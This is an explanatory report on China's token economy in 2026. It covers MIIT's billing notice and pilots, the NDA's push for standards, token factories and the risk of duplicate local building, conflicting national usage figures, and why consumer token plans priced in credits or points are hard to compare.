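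Wang Yuntao argues for common rules on practical grounds, citing a media test in which platforms running the same model solved the same school maths problem. The largest token count was ten times the smallest. If one platform used 500 tokens per answer and another used 5,000, a million answers at 8 yuan per million tokens would cost 4,000 yuan on the first and 40,000 yuan on the second.

This is good evidence that customers find it hard to predict their bills, but weaker evidence that a metering standard would lower them. Wang blames the differences partly on hidden instructions and on how platforms manage earlier text, so both token counts could be accurate. A standard could make sellers explain the difference, but it wouldn't make the more expensive service use fewer tokens.

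There is even less evidence on new sellers. In theory, a common standard lets a small seller prove that its bills are correct without first building a reputation. Hu has called for better industry standards and said that many small companies face high costs and lack suitable tools, according to CCTV's *按需用、可计价 词元消费时代全面来临* (2026), but he was describing companies that use AI, not those that sell it. The same report includes a Guizhou data company whose monthly token sales rose from tens of thousands of yuan to tens of millions in seven or eight months without a national billing standard.

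Standards can also make it harder for small sellers to compete. If an annual test cost 200,000 yuan, a company with sales of 10 million yuan would spend 2% of them on it, but one with sales of 1 billion would spend 0.02%. CAICT's speed requirement could exclude a cheap service that produces 30 tokens per second, even if its customers run their work overnight and don't mind waiting.

There is stronger evidence that small buyers would gain from a standard than that new sellers would. Small buyers could gain even if Shijie Wang's argument is right, since a standard could make bills clearer while giving an advantage to the companies that helped write it. If the SAC approves a token-billing project, it will list the drafting organisations, which would be the first solid evidence of who has that advantage.

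## What do the telecom regulator's billing rules require?

MIIT issued its billing rules before China had a national token standard. Document 459 of 2026, dated 24 September and published on 4 December, requires data-centre businesses to charge accurately, explain their charges and warn customers about their usage. Most of the notice concerns cloud computing in general. The word "token" appears only twice, first in a list of things that companies must count correctly and then in an example of billing that easily leads to disputes.

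MIIT writes "Token" in Latin letters both times, although *ciyuan* had been the official Chinese term for six months. Press reports made tokens sound more central to the notice than they are. Science and Technology Daily and Securities Times both said its overall aim included "token services". The published aim mentions cloud services, computing services "and other" new businesses, which could include tokens but doesn't name them.

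### Who has to act

MIIT addressed the notice to every province's communications administration, the three state-owned carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom), its research institute CAICT, and "relevant" Internet data centre (IDC) companies. The communications administrations, which are MIIT's local regulators, must do most of the supervising. Each one has to write a work plan, organise the carriers in its area and the cloud and computing companies registered there, and inspect their progress.

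A company's regulator depends on where the company is registered, even if it sells nationwide. If Beijing and Zhejiang write different plans, a company registered in Beijing and one registered in Zhejiang could sell the same model to the same customer under different local requirements.

Every company has to set up a working group under its head or another senior manager. The group checks the company's billing, corrects faults, tests whether the system meets the standards and reports on progress. Experts from the Telecom Billing Testing and Lightning Protection Testing Management Office are to explain the standards, train staff and help companies verify their systems.

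The notice contains no deadline for any of this. MIIT promises to monitor and assess the results but gives no date for that either.

### Internal rules and a common unit

The first of the notice's six tasks is for companies to write internal rules on applying billing standards, handling disputes and managing billing data, and to specify who is responsible for each step. A customer who disputes a token bill needs someone at the company who can find the record of each call. MIIT doesn't specify how long companies must keep those records, so a company with complete internal rules could delete them after a month and be unable to settle a complaint about an older bill.

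The second task concerns standards. MIIT wants companies to report what they need from new standards, join technical research and "explore" a scientific and uniform billing unit for the IDC business. An official from the ministry's telecom bureau repeated this aim to Xinhua on 4 December, without naming the unit.

There are at least two ways to read it. Companies could agree on a definition for each unit they already use, so that an hour of chip time, for example, means the same on every bill. Or they could adopt a single unit and convert everything into it, including server hours, storage and tokens. The first would be much easier, because a single unit would need conversion rates. An hour on a new chip provides more computing than an hour on an old one, and a token from a large model usually takes more computing than one from a small model. As with China Telecom's token coin, whoever set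 the rates would influence prices. MIIT hasn't indicated that the uniform unit will be the token.

### The billing test standards

For existing services, MIIT relies on a series of standards whose title translates roughly as "Technical Requirements and Test Methods for Checking the Billing of Internet Data Centre Services". Companies must speed up their use of these standards in all "availability zones" (groups of data centres with separate power and networks) for cloud servers and cloud storage. For computing services, they only need to start with "typical regions". The standards should eventually apply everywhere.

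MIIT's explanation of the notice refers to these as existing standards, so companies can already use them. But neither document mentions a part of the series on tokens. The ministry counts calls to large models as a computing service, so the tests for computing services might cover them, but MIIT doesn't specify whether those tests cover anything other than the hours that a customer uses a chip.

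A token part of the series would first have to specify what sellers must disclose to testers, because a test designed for servers would not be enough. A tester can check a server bill by renting a machine for ten hours and comparing the bill with a clock, or a storage bill by uploading 100 gigabytes, since time and file size don't depend on the seller. But a token count depends on the seller's tokenizer and on any instructions that the software adds to the customer's request. The tester also can't count reasoning that the seller keeps hidden.

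### Which counts must be accurate

Under the third task, the provincial administrations guide companies in making their measurements accurate. MIIT lists the items for each service.

| Service | What the company must measure accurately |
|---|---|
| Cloud servers | Running time and public network traffic |
| Cloud storage | Capacity, and number of read and write requests |
| AI computing | Hours of chip or processor-core use, and tokens in calls to large models |
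| Supercomputing | Time on computing nodes, and related network and storage use |

Tokens are the only item in the list without a common definition. The notice doesn't define a token, specify a tokenizer or set rules for images and sound. An inspector can therefore check a count's accuracy only against the seller's own rules. StepFun's count for a small image would pass, and so would Google's lower one if Google sold the service in China.

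MIIT also sets no permitted margin of error. A seller that overcounts by 0.1% breaks the rule as written, as does one that overcounts by 10%, so each provincial administration would have to decide which errors to pursue.

The wording covers the number of tokens but not their kind, so it would not stop a seller from billing cached input at the price of new input. An inspector could deal with this under the fourth task, which requires the billing system to match the published prices.

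### What customers should see

The fourth task is the most useful for customers. MIIT names two typical situations where disputes easily arise. One is token billing for complex, multi-turn conversations, in which the software keeps resending the earlier text.

The other is combined billing for AI agents in the cloud. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often with other tools. Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare a market report, and it calls the model forty times, runs a cloud server for twenty minutes and pays for some web searches. If the bill lists only "agent service, 6 yuan", the customer can't tell whether the model, the server or the searches cost the most, or whether the seller charged for the same step twice.

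To make such bills clearer, companies have to standardise how they generate, store, display and protect billing data. MIIT sets three priorities:

- publish all prices and charging rules clearly, and make sure the billing system follows them
- show the service specification, the details of usage and the make-up of the charge in bills and detailed records
- give users the necessary billing reminders and usage warnings.

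In June, when the carriers' token packages were new, Chen Ruihao of CAICT advised customers in a Xinhua article to prefer services with clear bills and usage figures they could look up. The notice requires the companies it covers to provide both.

How much this helps depends on what "service specification" means. Guizhou Mobile, China Mobile's subsidiary in Guizhou province, said in July that its platform sends simple questions to cheaper models and difficult ones to more powerful models. It offers models from several developers, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, whose tokenizers differ. MIIT's wording could mean the name of the model behind each call, which would let a customer check that every token has the right price, or only the name of the package, which would not.

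The same platform charges by tokens used, by prepaid token packs or by the number of calls, depending on the customer. Customers who pay by the call have less need for a detailed token record, but they still need to know what counts as one call when an agent contacts the model forty times.

Customers need usage warnings because even a short message can use many tokens. When National Business Daily tested some of the carriers' token products in June, typing "hello" used about 50,000 tokens, worth 0.125 yuan. At that rate, a 15-yuan package would cover 120 greetings. In the test, a package of that size ran out in less than an hour.

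With a warning, the reporter would have known that the package was running out, but not why a greeting used so many tokens. The software may have sent long instructions with the greeting, in which case the count could be correct. A detailed record might show that nearly all the tokens were input, but the notice doesn't require sellers to reveal the instructions.

MIIT also doesn't define which warnings are "necessary". It sets no threshold, such as 80% of a package, and doesn't require sellers to offer a spending limit. A message may be enough for a person chatting with a model, but an agent running overnight can use up a budget before anyone reads the message. In that case, a limit that stops the service would protect the customer better.

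The carriers should find it easier than most sellers to send warnings. Their plans track and bill AI use through mobile phone accounts, alongside data and text messages, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Top Phone Companies Launch Packages Covering AI Use*. They could probably adapt the alerts they already send when a customer's mobile data runs low. But insiders told Sixth Tone that the packages' main buyers were government bodies and state-owned companies. These buyers may need a breakdown of use by department or project more than a text message.

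### Monitoring and penalties

The fifth task is for the provincial administrations to monitor billing regularly. They can use monitoring platforms, technical spot checks or company reports. They should look for abnormal errors, charging rules that don't meet the requirements, and disputes involving groups of customers.

These methods differ a lot in how well they detect errors. A company's report covers only the errors it knows about and is willing to disclose, while a spot check can find others. Complaints are a poor guide to small errors. If a meter overcounts by 2%, a customer with a monthly bill of 50 yuan loses about 1 yuan and will probably never notice. MIIT lets each province choose its own mix of methods.

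In January, MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China by the end of 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported. The system is meant to help match the supply of computing power with demand. It doesn't check bills, and MIIT hasn't announced plans to connect it to billing data.

The last task sets out what happens to companies that break the rules. It covers two kinds of conduct: evading billing supervision by concealment, deception or obstruction, and harming users through inaccurate billing systems or charges that don't match the published prices. The provincial administrations can respond in several ways:

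- summon the company's managers for a formal talk (约谈)
- issue a public criticism (通报)
- order the company to correct the problem by a deadline
- put the company on a list of telecom businesses with bad records or a list of dishonest businesses, and supervise it more closely.

The lists are only for cases that meet a legal definition of dishonesty, so an ordinary software error would probably not be enough.

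The notice sets no fine, token price or price ceiling, and it doesn't require a company to refund customers it has overcharged. An order to correct a billing problem could include refunds, but MIIT doesn't say it must. Customers can still complain to the market regulator or sue.

These sanctions are financially mild for a large seller. They may still work reasonably well, because the regulator that issues them also licenses the company, and because a publicly criticized company could lose business from the government bodies and state-owned companies that buy token packages. The risk of losing business is smaller for a seller with few such customers.

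### The pilots in four places

MIIT's most direct work on tokens is a set of pilots that aren't in the notice. According to the ministry's explanation, these pilots on billing for large-model tokens began in August 2026 in Beijing, Zhejiang, Anhui and Guizhou. They aim to standardise what companies count and charge for, verify token usage, look for billing risks, and draw lessons for wider use.

Securities Times attributes the pilots to the notice, probably because MIIT published the two documents together. MIIT also describes the pilots as following the notice's requirements, although they started the month before the notice's date. Officials may have been working from a draft.

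MIIT has not named the participants or published any results, and Science and Technology Daily's report of 6 December included neither. The ministry has not explained why it chose these places, but they would give it a good range of sellers. Beijing is home to Baidu and Moonshot AI, Zhejiang to Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Anhui to the speech and language technology company iFlytek. The business news outlet Yan Caijing reported in October that Zhejiang also has local state-owned sellers in Jiaxing and Wenzhou.

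Guizhou has large data centres and some fast-growing token businesses. One of them, the data company DataBao, said its daily volume rose from less than 3 billion tokens at the start of the year to tens of billions by August, according to Guizhou Daily. Guizhou Mobile's platform had passed 10 billion tokens a day by July. There is no evidence that either company took part in the pilot, though both would be natural candidates.

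The value of the pilots depends mostly on how officials verified usage. If they compared bills with the sellers' own logs, they could find mistakes in the billing software, such as a wrong price, but they would need a separate count to find a meter that logged the wrong number.

### Which sellers the rules cover

MIIT's catalogue of telecom services lists the IDC business as a licensed category. This category includes looking after customers' servers in a data centre and renting out servers and storage. Since the 2015 edition, it has also included most cloud services, under the name "internet resource collaboration services". The catalogue is older than the market for tokens and has no separate category for selling access to a language model.

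Yan Caijing describes several kinds of token seller, which get their computing power from different sources. The table also includes cloud companies. MIIT has not published a list of the companies it considers "relevant", so the table gives a likely reading of the rules.

| Seller | Source of computing power | Does the notice apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom carriers | Mostly their own data centres | Yes, MIIT names all three |
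| Cloud companies | Mostly their own data centres | Yes, if they sell under an IDC licence |
| Platforms that run open models | Bought or assembled from others | Unclear |
| Model developers | Their own or rented | Unclear |
| Local state-owned companies | Facilities they fund or build | Probably for computing, less clearly for tokens |

The unclear cases include some of the best-known sellers. Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, opened a shop on Alibaba's Tmall site in September that sells coding subscriptions. Each subscription includes a quota of credits, which Zhipu calculates from token use, and Zhipu charges its standard rates for anything above the quota. To check the bill, a customer would need to see both the token count and how it converts into credits. But if Zhipu rents its servers and sells only the model's output, it could argue that it is a cloud company's customer and doesn't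 run a data-centre business.

SiliconFlow, a platform that runs open models on computing power it buys or organises, could make a similar argument. Local state-owned companies usually pay for and run the computing facilities, Yan Caijing reports, while a technology company installs and tunes the model. The notice doesn't settle which of the two is responsible for a wrong token count.

There is a good argument for applying the rules broadly. MIIT lists tokens in model calls among the things that IDC businesses bill for, which suggests that it sees selling those calls as part of the IDC business. But the ministry addressed the notice only to existing categories of licensed business and did not change their definitions. A billing notice would also be an unusual way to bring a new group of companies under a licence.

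If MIIT takes the narrow view, customers using the same model could have different protections depending on where they buy it. Someone who used a DeepSeek model through a carrier would be entitled to an itemised bill and usage warnings under the notice, but someone who bought it directly from DeepSeek might not be, unless DeepSeek also counted as an IDC business.

### How this relates to the NDA's work

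At the Guiyang expo in August, the NDA's Liu Liehong compared tokens to the units in which people pay for electricity and gas, Guizhou Daily reported. He also called the token an important basic unit of measurement for the age of AI, according to Xing. By contrast, MIIT treats the token as one of about ten items that a data-centre business might put on a bill.

The NDA's committee, TC609, could define how companies count each kind of token, and MIIT's billing office could test whether they follow those definitions, since MIIT can order the companies it licenses to correct their systems. This division should be easier to arrange because the committee's secretariat belongs to an MIIT institute.

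But the two authorities have not announced such a division. The notice doesn't mention the NDA, and the summary of Liu's speech in Changsha doesn't mention MIIT. Both plan work on billing standards, so they could write two separate ones. MIIT can issue its standard first, because the Standardization Law allows a ministry to set an industry standard where no recommended national standard exists. If a national standard on token billing followed, the authorities would have to reconcile the two, and companies that had rebuilt their systems to meet MIIT's might have to change them again.

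Liu and MIIT are most likely to disagree about the uniform billing unit. Liu has promoted the token as the unit for settling payments since March. MIIT has asked companies to find a unit that works for the whole IDC business, where many customers rent servers or storage and don't use tokens.

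## What are token factories, and why does the government warn of duplicate building?

A token factory, which Xinhua compares to a power plant, sells tokens instead of renting out machines. Its customers don't have to install, tune or run a model themselves, and they pay only for the tokens they use.

This changes who pays for idle machines. A company that rents a server for a month pays for the whole month, even if it uses the server for two hours a day. A token customer pays nothing for the other 22 hours, so the factory has to recover the cost of that idle time from the tokens it sells. If several cities build factories for the same customers, the owners, many of them state companies, bear the loss. In November, Liu warned about low-quality duplicate building in this business.

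### From chips to tokens

The operator first buys or rents chips and supplies them with power. It then deploys models on them, adapting each model's software to each make of chip. Yan Caijing reports that the same chip can produce tokens at very different speeds and costs depending on the model. SiliconFlow, a platform that runs open models, has supported more than 170 models and more than ten kinds of chip.

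Xiong Wenxuan, a manager at one of the companies behind a token factory in Ya'an, Sichuan, told Science and Technology Daily that ordinary computing power is like crude oil. He compared the factory to a refinery that turns the oil into fuel for a particular engine.

The factory's scheduling software then decides which machine handles each request and combines requests to keep the chips busy. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) gives the example of Mooncake, a system from Chinese computer scientist Zheng Weimin's team. Normally the same chips alternate between processing questions and generating answers. Mooncake assigns a separate group of chips to each task, which lets the same amount of hardware handle 75% more requests.

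Customers reach all the models through one interface, with one account and one access key. Yan Caijing reports that the research firm Third Bridge calls such a platform a "universal socket" because a developer can switch between models based on price, speed or type of task without connecting to each one separately. The factory meters the tokens in each request and deducts the charge from the customer's balance, package or voucher.

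### Beijing, Ya'an and Chengdu

Beijing's first token factory opened on 10 June 2026 in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, also called E-Town. The Beijing government put the first phase's capacity at 1.4 trillion tokens a day, with a long-term goal of 10 trillion. The plan is to link the factory to sites with renewable electricity in Zhangjiakou and Ulanqab.

The government did not specify which kinds of token the 1.4 trillion includes. In the ten-turn conversation from the first section, the model read 25,500 tokens and wrote 2,000. If the factory's capacity includes both kinds and its customers have similar conversations, the factory would generate only about 100 billion tokens of answers a day.

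The factory's response times are also hard to interpret. Half of all tasks get a response within six seconds and 90% within ten. If "response" means the first token, the factory is far slower than CAICT's performance baseline of 0.9 seconds. If it means a complete answer, the answers must be fairly short. At CAICT's minimum speed of 55 tokens per second, a factory could write about 280 tokens in six seconds, including a 0.9-second wait for the first token.

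The performance benchmark released at the opening could settle such questions if it defined a standard task and how to time it. The Beijing government called it China's first benchmark for token factories and said it was open-source, so other operators can run the same tests. The government also hoped it would reduce wasted resources. But the announcement did not list the tests or give the factory's own score.

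The factory in Ya'an started production at the end of August. Shutian Data Group built it with a research laboratory, Tianfu Jiangxi, to use the area's cheap hydropower. Its first customers included media and marketing companies in Shanghai and Chengdu. Ya'an's data industry had depended on renting out server rooms. Xiong expected the factory to increase the value added to basic computing power by two to three times.

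Chengdu's "factory" is closer to a marketplace. *成都首个Token工厂亮相 打造西部算力调度与Token经济枢纽* (Chen Yufang, 2026) describes a public platform that the city launched with China Telecom on 23 September. The platform pools computing power from different owners, adapts models, meters tokens and sells access to government offices, manufacturers, hospitals and schools. Companies can also use it to claim and spend public vouchers. The launch report doesn't give the platform's capacity, so it can't be compared with that of Beijing's factory.

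Wuxi, in eastern China, was also building a token factory in May, according to China Daily's *China monetizes computing power via tokens* (2026), which gives no figures for it.

The term therefore covers a site with its own machines, a partnership between a data company and a laboratory, and a city platform that mostly resells other people's capacity. Officials would have to find out what each factory does before deciding whether two of them duplicate each other.

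### How many tokens China uses

The case for building token factories is based on national demand. *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026) reports the figures that Liu gave on 24 March. Officials have since given two different figures for June.

| Period | Average tokens per day | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | NDA |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | NDA |
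| March 2026 | More than 140 trillion | NDA |
| June 2026 | More than 500 trillion | NDA, according to Xinhua |
| June 2026 | More than 175 trillion | CCID, a research institute under MIIT |

The CCID figure comes from the institute's 31 October report on innovation trends, but the Sichuan news outlet Chuanguan News credits the 500 trillion to MIIT, the ministry above CCID. People's Daily Online reported that the organisers still used the March figure at a press conference for the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November.

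Usage grew by 40% between December and March. Another three months at that pace would have brought it to 196 trillion in June, close to CCID's figure. To reach 500 trillion, it would have needed to grow by more than 250% in those three months.

Growth that fast is possible because AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Qiao Zhongliang, the head of the AI company Xiaoyu Zhizao, told Beijing Business Today that his whole company used about 4 billion tokens a month at the start of the year. By November he was using 150 billion a month himself, with four or five agents working at once. But one heavy user's consumption doesn't show what happened nationally, and a change in the counting method could also explain the jump.

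None of these announcements explains the counting method. It would need rules on whether to include cached input and a company's use of its own model, and on how to avoid counting a request twice when one platform passes it to another. Cached input alone could account for the difference between the June figures. Including the repeated history raises the ten-turn conversation from 5,000 tokens to 27,500, which is 5.5 times as many, while the larger June figure, 500 trillion, is only 2.9 times the smaller one, 175 trillion.

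Chinese media also cite figures from OpenRouter, a US platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Securities Daily reported that Chinese models handled 18.81 trillion tokens there in the third week of June, or about 2.7 trillion a day. This count covers only one platform with mainly overseas users, so it can't confirm either national figure.

Every count shows very fast growth. The larger June figure would fill about 360 factories the size of Beijing's first phase, and the smaller one 125. But existing suppliers already meet much of this demand. Zhang Jinrui, an official at Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, told Beijing Daily in September that Doubao, ByteDance's AI service, had passed 180 trillion tokens, apparently per day. ByteDance is unlikely to move that work to a city-owned factory unless it runs short of machines, so a new factory has to find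 customers elsewhere.

### Who is investing

Model developers have the clearest reason to invest because they can sell something other companies don't have. According to Yan Caijing, Zhipu earned 825 million yuan from its model platform in the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its revenue, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) was 24.6%. Zhipu still made an adjusted net loss of 1.96 billion yuan because the margin did not cover its spending on research, training and infrastructure.

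Companies that run other developers' models have a harder time. SiliconFlow, which Yan Caijing says has been called China's largest token factory, raised almost 2.9 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Its investors include state funds, a China Mobile fund and several local governments' investment companies. It handled about 579 billion tokens a day in April, less than half the capacity that Beijing's first factory announced in June.

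SiliconFlow's prospectus shows how the business worked in 2025:

| | Token services | Installation at customers' sites |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 29.3 million yuan | 26.1 million yuan |
| Gross margin | −119% | 82.5% |

SiliconFlow spent 2.19 yuan on providing tokens for every yuan it earned from them. It had to rent computing power before customers arrived, and its computing costs for the year were higher than its total revenue. It also gave users vouchers that cost it 54 million yuan in computing power. A young company may accept such losses to gain customers, and SiliconFlow's margins may have improved since. But the figures give cities reason to doubt that a token factory will pay for itself quickly.

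The telecom carriers, which already sell token packages, also work with local governments. In Nanchang, an investment company owned by the city's high-tech zone built Jiangxi province's first token factory with China Mobile, Science and Technology Daily reported in October.

City-owned companies are investing partly because their old business has shrunk. They used to build roads and industrial parks, relying on borrowing, land development and government payments. After the property market fell and income from land declined, many turned to industrial investment. Some already own data centres and have local government offices as customers, so selling tokens looks like a small step. In Guangzhou, a district-owned company offers subscribers to its "model supermarket" 600 million free tokens a month for three months.

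An expert consulted by Third Bridge doubted that the carriers and city platforms were token retailers. The expert thought carriers mainly supply spare capacity to model developers that run short of chips, while city platforms mainly hold computing assets. If that is right, many of the new factories still depend on renting out machines.

### Beijing's action plan

On 18 September, Beijing's city government became the first provincial-level government to publish a plan for the token economy, covering 2026 to 2028. Officials forecast that the industry, from factories to applications, could exceed 1 trillion yuan during the current five-year plan, which ends in 2030.

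The plan contains ten measures. Xinhua reported that the city will write a grading standard for factories and make it easier for them to get land, energy quotas and network connections. The city will also give extra support to leading factories. The grading covers the number of models a factory has adapted, as well as the speed, caching and energy measures mentioned earlier.

Beijing also wants to treat platforms that distribute tokens as public infrastructure, much like power grids. Other measures promote AI agents, train engineers and help companies sell services abroad. Banks are to develop loans for computing sites and token use, including medium- and long-term credit, according to China News Service.

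The plan includes quality tests because, according to Chen Guangming, another official at the economy bureau, users can get vastly different results from the same model through different sellers. Software companies and independent testers are to build a test platform, which would fund itself by selling extra services, such as advice and software that directs each request to a suitable model. Those sales could create a conflict of interest, since a tester that earns money by directing customers to sellers has a stake in which sellers do well.

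Chen also told Beijing Daily that standards for token factories were not yet uniform and that some tokens were "idling" (空转). He didn't define the term, but it probably means that software uses tokens without producing anything useful, such as when an agent keeps repeating a failed step. He said that the city would not set token prices and that it hoped grading would discourage idling.

### Why cities might build too much

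A city that pays for a factory hopes to gain investment, jobs and a local AI industry. If the factory takes customers from a neighbouring city, the neighbour bears that loss. Each project can therefore look reasonable to the officials who approve it, even when the country gets too many factories.

Cities already appear to be competing to launch token factories. Local reports described the sites in Beijing, Ya'an, Chengdu and Nanchang as the first in their city or province, and Chengdu's launched less than a month after Ya'an's. In August, Sichuan's provincial government promised to support token factories in computing parks and "token application demonstration parks", Yicai reported.

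Some subsidies pay for capacity whether or not anyone uses it. In August, E-Town offered AI companies 30% of the cost of renting computing power, up to 20 million yuan. Suppose a company rents machines for 10 million yuan. It would receive 3 million yuan even if it sold no tokens. If it sold 8 million yuan's worth, then ignoring its other costs, it would lose 2 million yuan without the subsidy and make 1 million with it.

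Chengdu has proposed subsidising use instead. Its draft would provide up to 100 million yuan in token vouchers a year, capped at 2 million per recipient, according to Chuanguan News. This protects better against idle machines, because the city pays only when somebody uses a model. But companies with free tokens may care less about wasting them, which would add to the idling that worries Beijing.

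Cheap electricity gives western cities another reason to build, but it lowers a token factory's total cost only slightly. Huang Yu, an associate professor at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, estimated that the falling value of the chips makes up 60% to 70% of a token factory's costs, and electricity about 10%. At those shares, a city that offers power at half price reduces the total cost by about 5%.

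Unsold capacity raises the cost per token much more than cheap hydropower can lower it. A factory with costs of 100 might spend 65 on chips, 10 on electricity and 25 on other fixed expenses. If it sold half as many tokens and used half as much electricity, its costs would fall only to 95, so each token would cost 90% more to produce.

Profit estimates differ for the same reason. Chen Hui, who runs the Ya'an factory, told Chuanguan News that a high-end machine at full load could bring in ten times as much from tokens as from rent, based on Zhipu's listed prices. The expert from Third Bridge said renting out a server by the month earns more, because token factories need enough machines for the daytime peak and leave most idle at night.

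Both can be right. At Zhipu's prices, a factory would earn as much as the rent by selling 10% of its capacity. If competition forced it to charge a quarter of those prices, it would have to sell 40%, plus more to cover the extra staff and software. A second factory nearby could lower both the price and the share of capacity sold.

Officials have given similar warnings about other industries. In August 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the NDA's parent body, promised to stop local governments from rushing into new fields together, and it has since warned about humanoid robots. A commentary on the Beijing news site Jingbao Wang recalled low-quality duplicate building in electric cars, batteries and solar panels, and criticised places that build industrial parks before they have an industry. Liu's warning used familiar language, so it doesn't prove he had found a surplus of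 token factories.

### Idle centres in 2025, shortages in 2026

AI computing had already gone through one such cycle. Local governments and private investors announced hundreds of data centres in 2023 and 2024, many for training new models. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review described newly built centres standing empty and cited two Chinese outlets that said up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. In July, Reuters reported that centres were running at about 20% to 30% of capacity and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus.

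The 80% is an upper estimate and covers only new facilities. Some centres were also in the wrong place. Developers had chosen remote areas for their cheap electricity, but companies that answer users' questions in real time often prefer machines closer to their customers.

In 2026 the main complaint was instead that supply fell short of demand. A CAICT report cited by Chuanguan News found that limits on chips and electricity were widening the gap and pushing up prices. Chen Hui said the most important equipment was hard to buy at any price. Large internet companies were signing long-term contracts to secure computing power, according to Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*.

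The shortage was worse in some regions than others. Kang Zhao, the editor of a telecom news site, told Beijing Business Today in November that Beijing had no hard bottleneck because it was adding capacity and drawing on nearby regions. Sichuan's factories could not yet meet demand from companies in the province.

Some machines can sit idle even during a national shortage. China had 2.45 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of July, CCTV reported. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The figure is the total capacity of installed chips, including older ones and any that run no popular model well. A customer who needs a fast answer from a large model at 10 a.m. can't use a chip that is too slow, lacks the right software or is free only at night.

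Skilled staff are also scarce, and a city without them can produce far fewer tokens than a neighbour with the same chips. Chen Hui said few people in Sichuan could tune models to run efficiently, and that such engineers could earn 2 million yuan a year.

The evidence therefore supports a warning about some token factories rather than all of them. In late 2026 China needed more good computing power, and even a poorly planned site might find customers while the shortage lasted. The danger is greater for factories that open after supply has caught up with demand, especially if they have ordinary chips, no model of their own and few local customers. JPMorgan predicts that the tokens China uses to run AI models will grow about 370-fold between 2025 and 2030, which means more than tripling every year. Many weak projects may survive if growth is that fast, but their owners will still have to pay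 for the chips if it slows.

### What standards could do about it

A common way to count tokens would help investors see how much of its capacity a factory sells. If a factory that can produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day bills customers for 350 billion, it is selling 25% of its capacity. Today, one operator could include cached input in both figures and another could leave it out, so their percentages would not be comparable.

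The count would also have to separate paid tokens from free ones. SiliconFlow's vouchers cost almost as much as its revenue in 2025, so a factory can be busy without many paying customers. A bank that offers "token loans", which Anhui province encourages, would need to know which tokens were paid for.

Beijing's published grading measures don't include the share of capacity sold. An empty factory could do well on some of them, because with no queue its first token arrives quickly and its engineers have time to adapt more models. The city could fix this by adding paid use to the grading, but it would have to keep operators from inflating the figure with purchases by related companies.

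Quality tests could prevent some duplicate building. A city may want its own factory because it doesn't trust a distant seller to provide the full version of a model. If an independent test showed that the distant service was just as good, the city could buy tokens there instead of building. The same test could identify factories that charge less because they run a weaker version.

Common interfaces and counting rules would also make it easier to use existing machines. Beijing Business Today reports that MIIT is exploring "computing banks", where companies could deposit idle capacity and draw on capacity elsewhere or at another time. This could help a factory whose machines are idle at night, but only if customers have work that can wait.

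Standards have much less influence on the decision to build. A city can meet every rule for counting tokens and still open a factory that nobody needs. A grading system may even encourage more building if local leaders compete for the top grade. To prevent unneeded building, governments would have to make land, credit or subsidies depend on evidence of demand. Neither Liu's speech nor the published summaries of Beijing's plan include such a condition.

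Chengdu has come closest, with a platform meant to produce a map of computing use across the city that officials can consult before they approve major projects. But the map covers only Chengdu, so it would not show whether a factory in Ya'an, less than five milliseconds away by network, had spare machines.

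## Why are token prices hard to compare, and what would a standard have to fix?

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese consumers could buy tokens from telecom operators or, through online shops, from model developers. The operators sell a stated number of tokens, but several of the developers' plans use other units, which customers can't convert into tokens before they buy.

### Tokens as a consumer product

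The three carriers' token packages, on sale since May, cost from a few yuan to several tens of yuan and contain millions to tens of millions of tokens, according to Tongji University's *Wang Hongwei* (2026), a translated report from the state broadcaster CCTV. One package can cover models from several developers. Cao Feng, a department head at CAICT's AI institute, said that a customer could in future use one allowance across a phone, browser and smart TV instead of subscribing separately to five or six apps.

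Model developers followed in September. The day after Zhipu's Tmall shop opened, Tmall launched a top-up centre for tokens with plans from five companies, the technology news site DoNews reported. Until then, most buyers were software developers, who ordered from each company's own site and had to understand access keys and control panels, according to Li Jie's *今年“双11”，你“囤词元”了吗？* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of People's Daily. Consumers can now buy a voucher they use up and replace, like phone credit, or a monthly or yearly subscription with a fixed allowance.

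Tmall then made tokens a product category for Singles' Day, China's big November shopping festival. First-day sales were 450% higher than a month earlier, but from a low base, since Zhipu's shop had sold only about 300 token products in more than a month. On 2 November, a popular livestream sold 100,000 membership cards for Alibaba's Qwen office assistant in half an hour. Each cost 0.01 yuan, so the sale is weak evidence that consumers will pay the normal price.

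### Comparing four plans

In October, a Beijing Daily reporter tried to compare the developers' plans on Tmall and found that they used three different units. The table also includes a China Telecom package that Yan Caijing described the same month.

| Plan | Price per month | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom trial package | 9.9 yuan | 10 million tokens a month |
| Alibaba Cloud Lite | 39 yuan (normally 60) | 11,500 "Credits" a month |
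| Zhipu Lite | 118 yuan | 10,000 points a week |
| MiniMax Go | 24.5 yuan (normally 49) | Visible only as a progress bar |

China Telecom's package works out at 0.99 yuan per million tokens. If an ordinary question and its answer use 2,000 tokens in total, the package covers about 5,000 exchanges, and each costs about 0.002 yuan. That estimate depends heavily on the software. In National Business Daily's test, a "hello" used 50,000 tokens, and at that rate the package would last for 200 messages.

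To put a plan with credits on the same scale, a customer would need to know how many credits the seller deducts for a million tokens. If that number is *r*, then

price per million tokens = price of the plan × *r* ÷ credits in the plan

The Alibaba Cloud plan's price per million tokens is 39 × *r* ÷ 11,500 yuan, where *r* is the number of credits deducted per million tokens. At 100 credits the price would be 0.34 yuan, and at 1,000 it would be 3.39 yuan. It would match China Telecom's price at about 292 credits. Zhipu's plan provides roughly 42,900 points in a 30-day month and would match China Telecom's price at about 360 points per million tokens.

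Neither plan has a single value of *r*. One shop's customer service told Beijing Daily that the deduction for each call depends on the model, the number of tokens, the thinking mode and the use of tools. A customer would therefore need a table of rates and a good idea of which models and tools they would use. Tencent Cloud publishes such coefficients for its own token plan, so sellers can disclose them.

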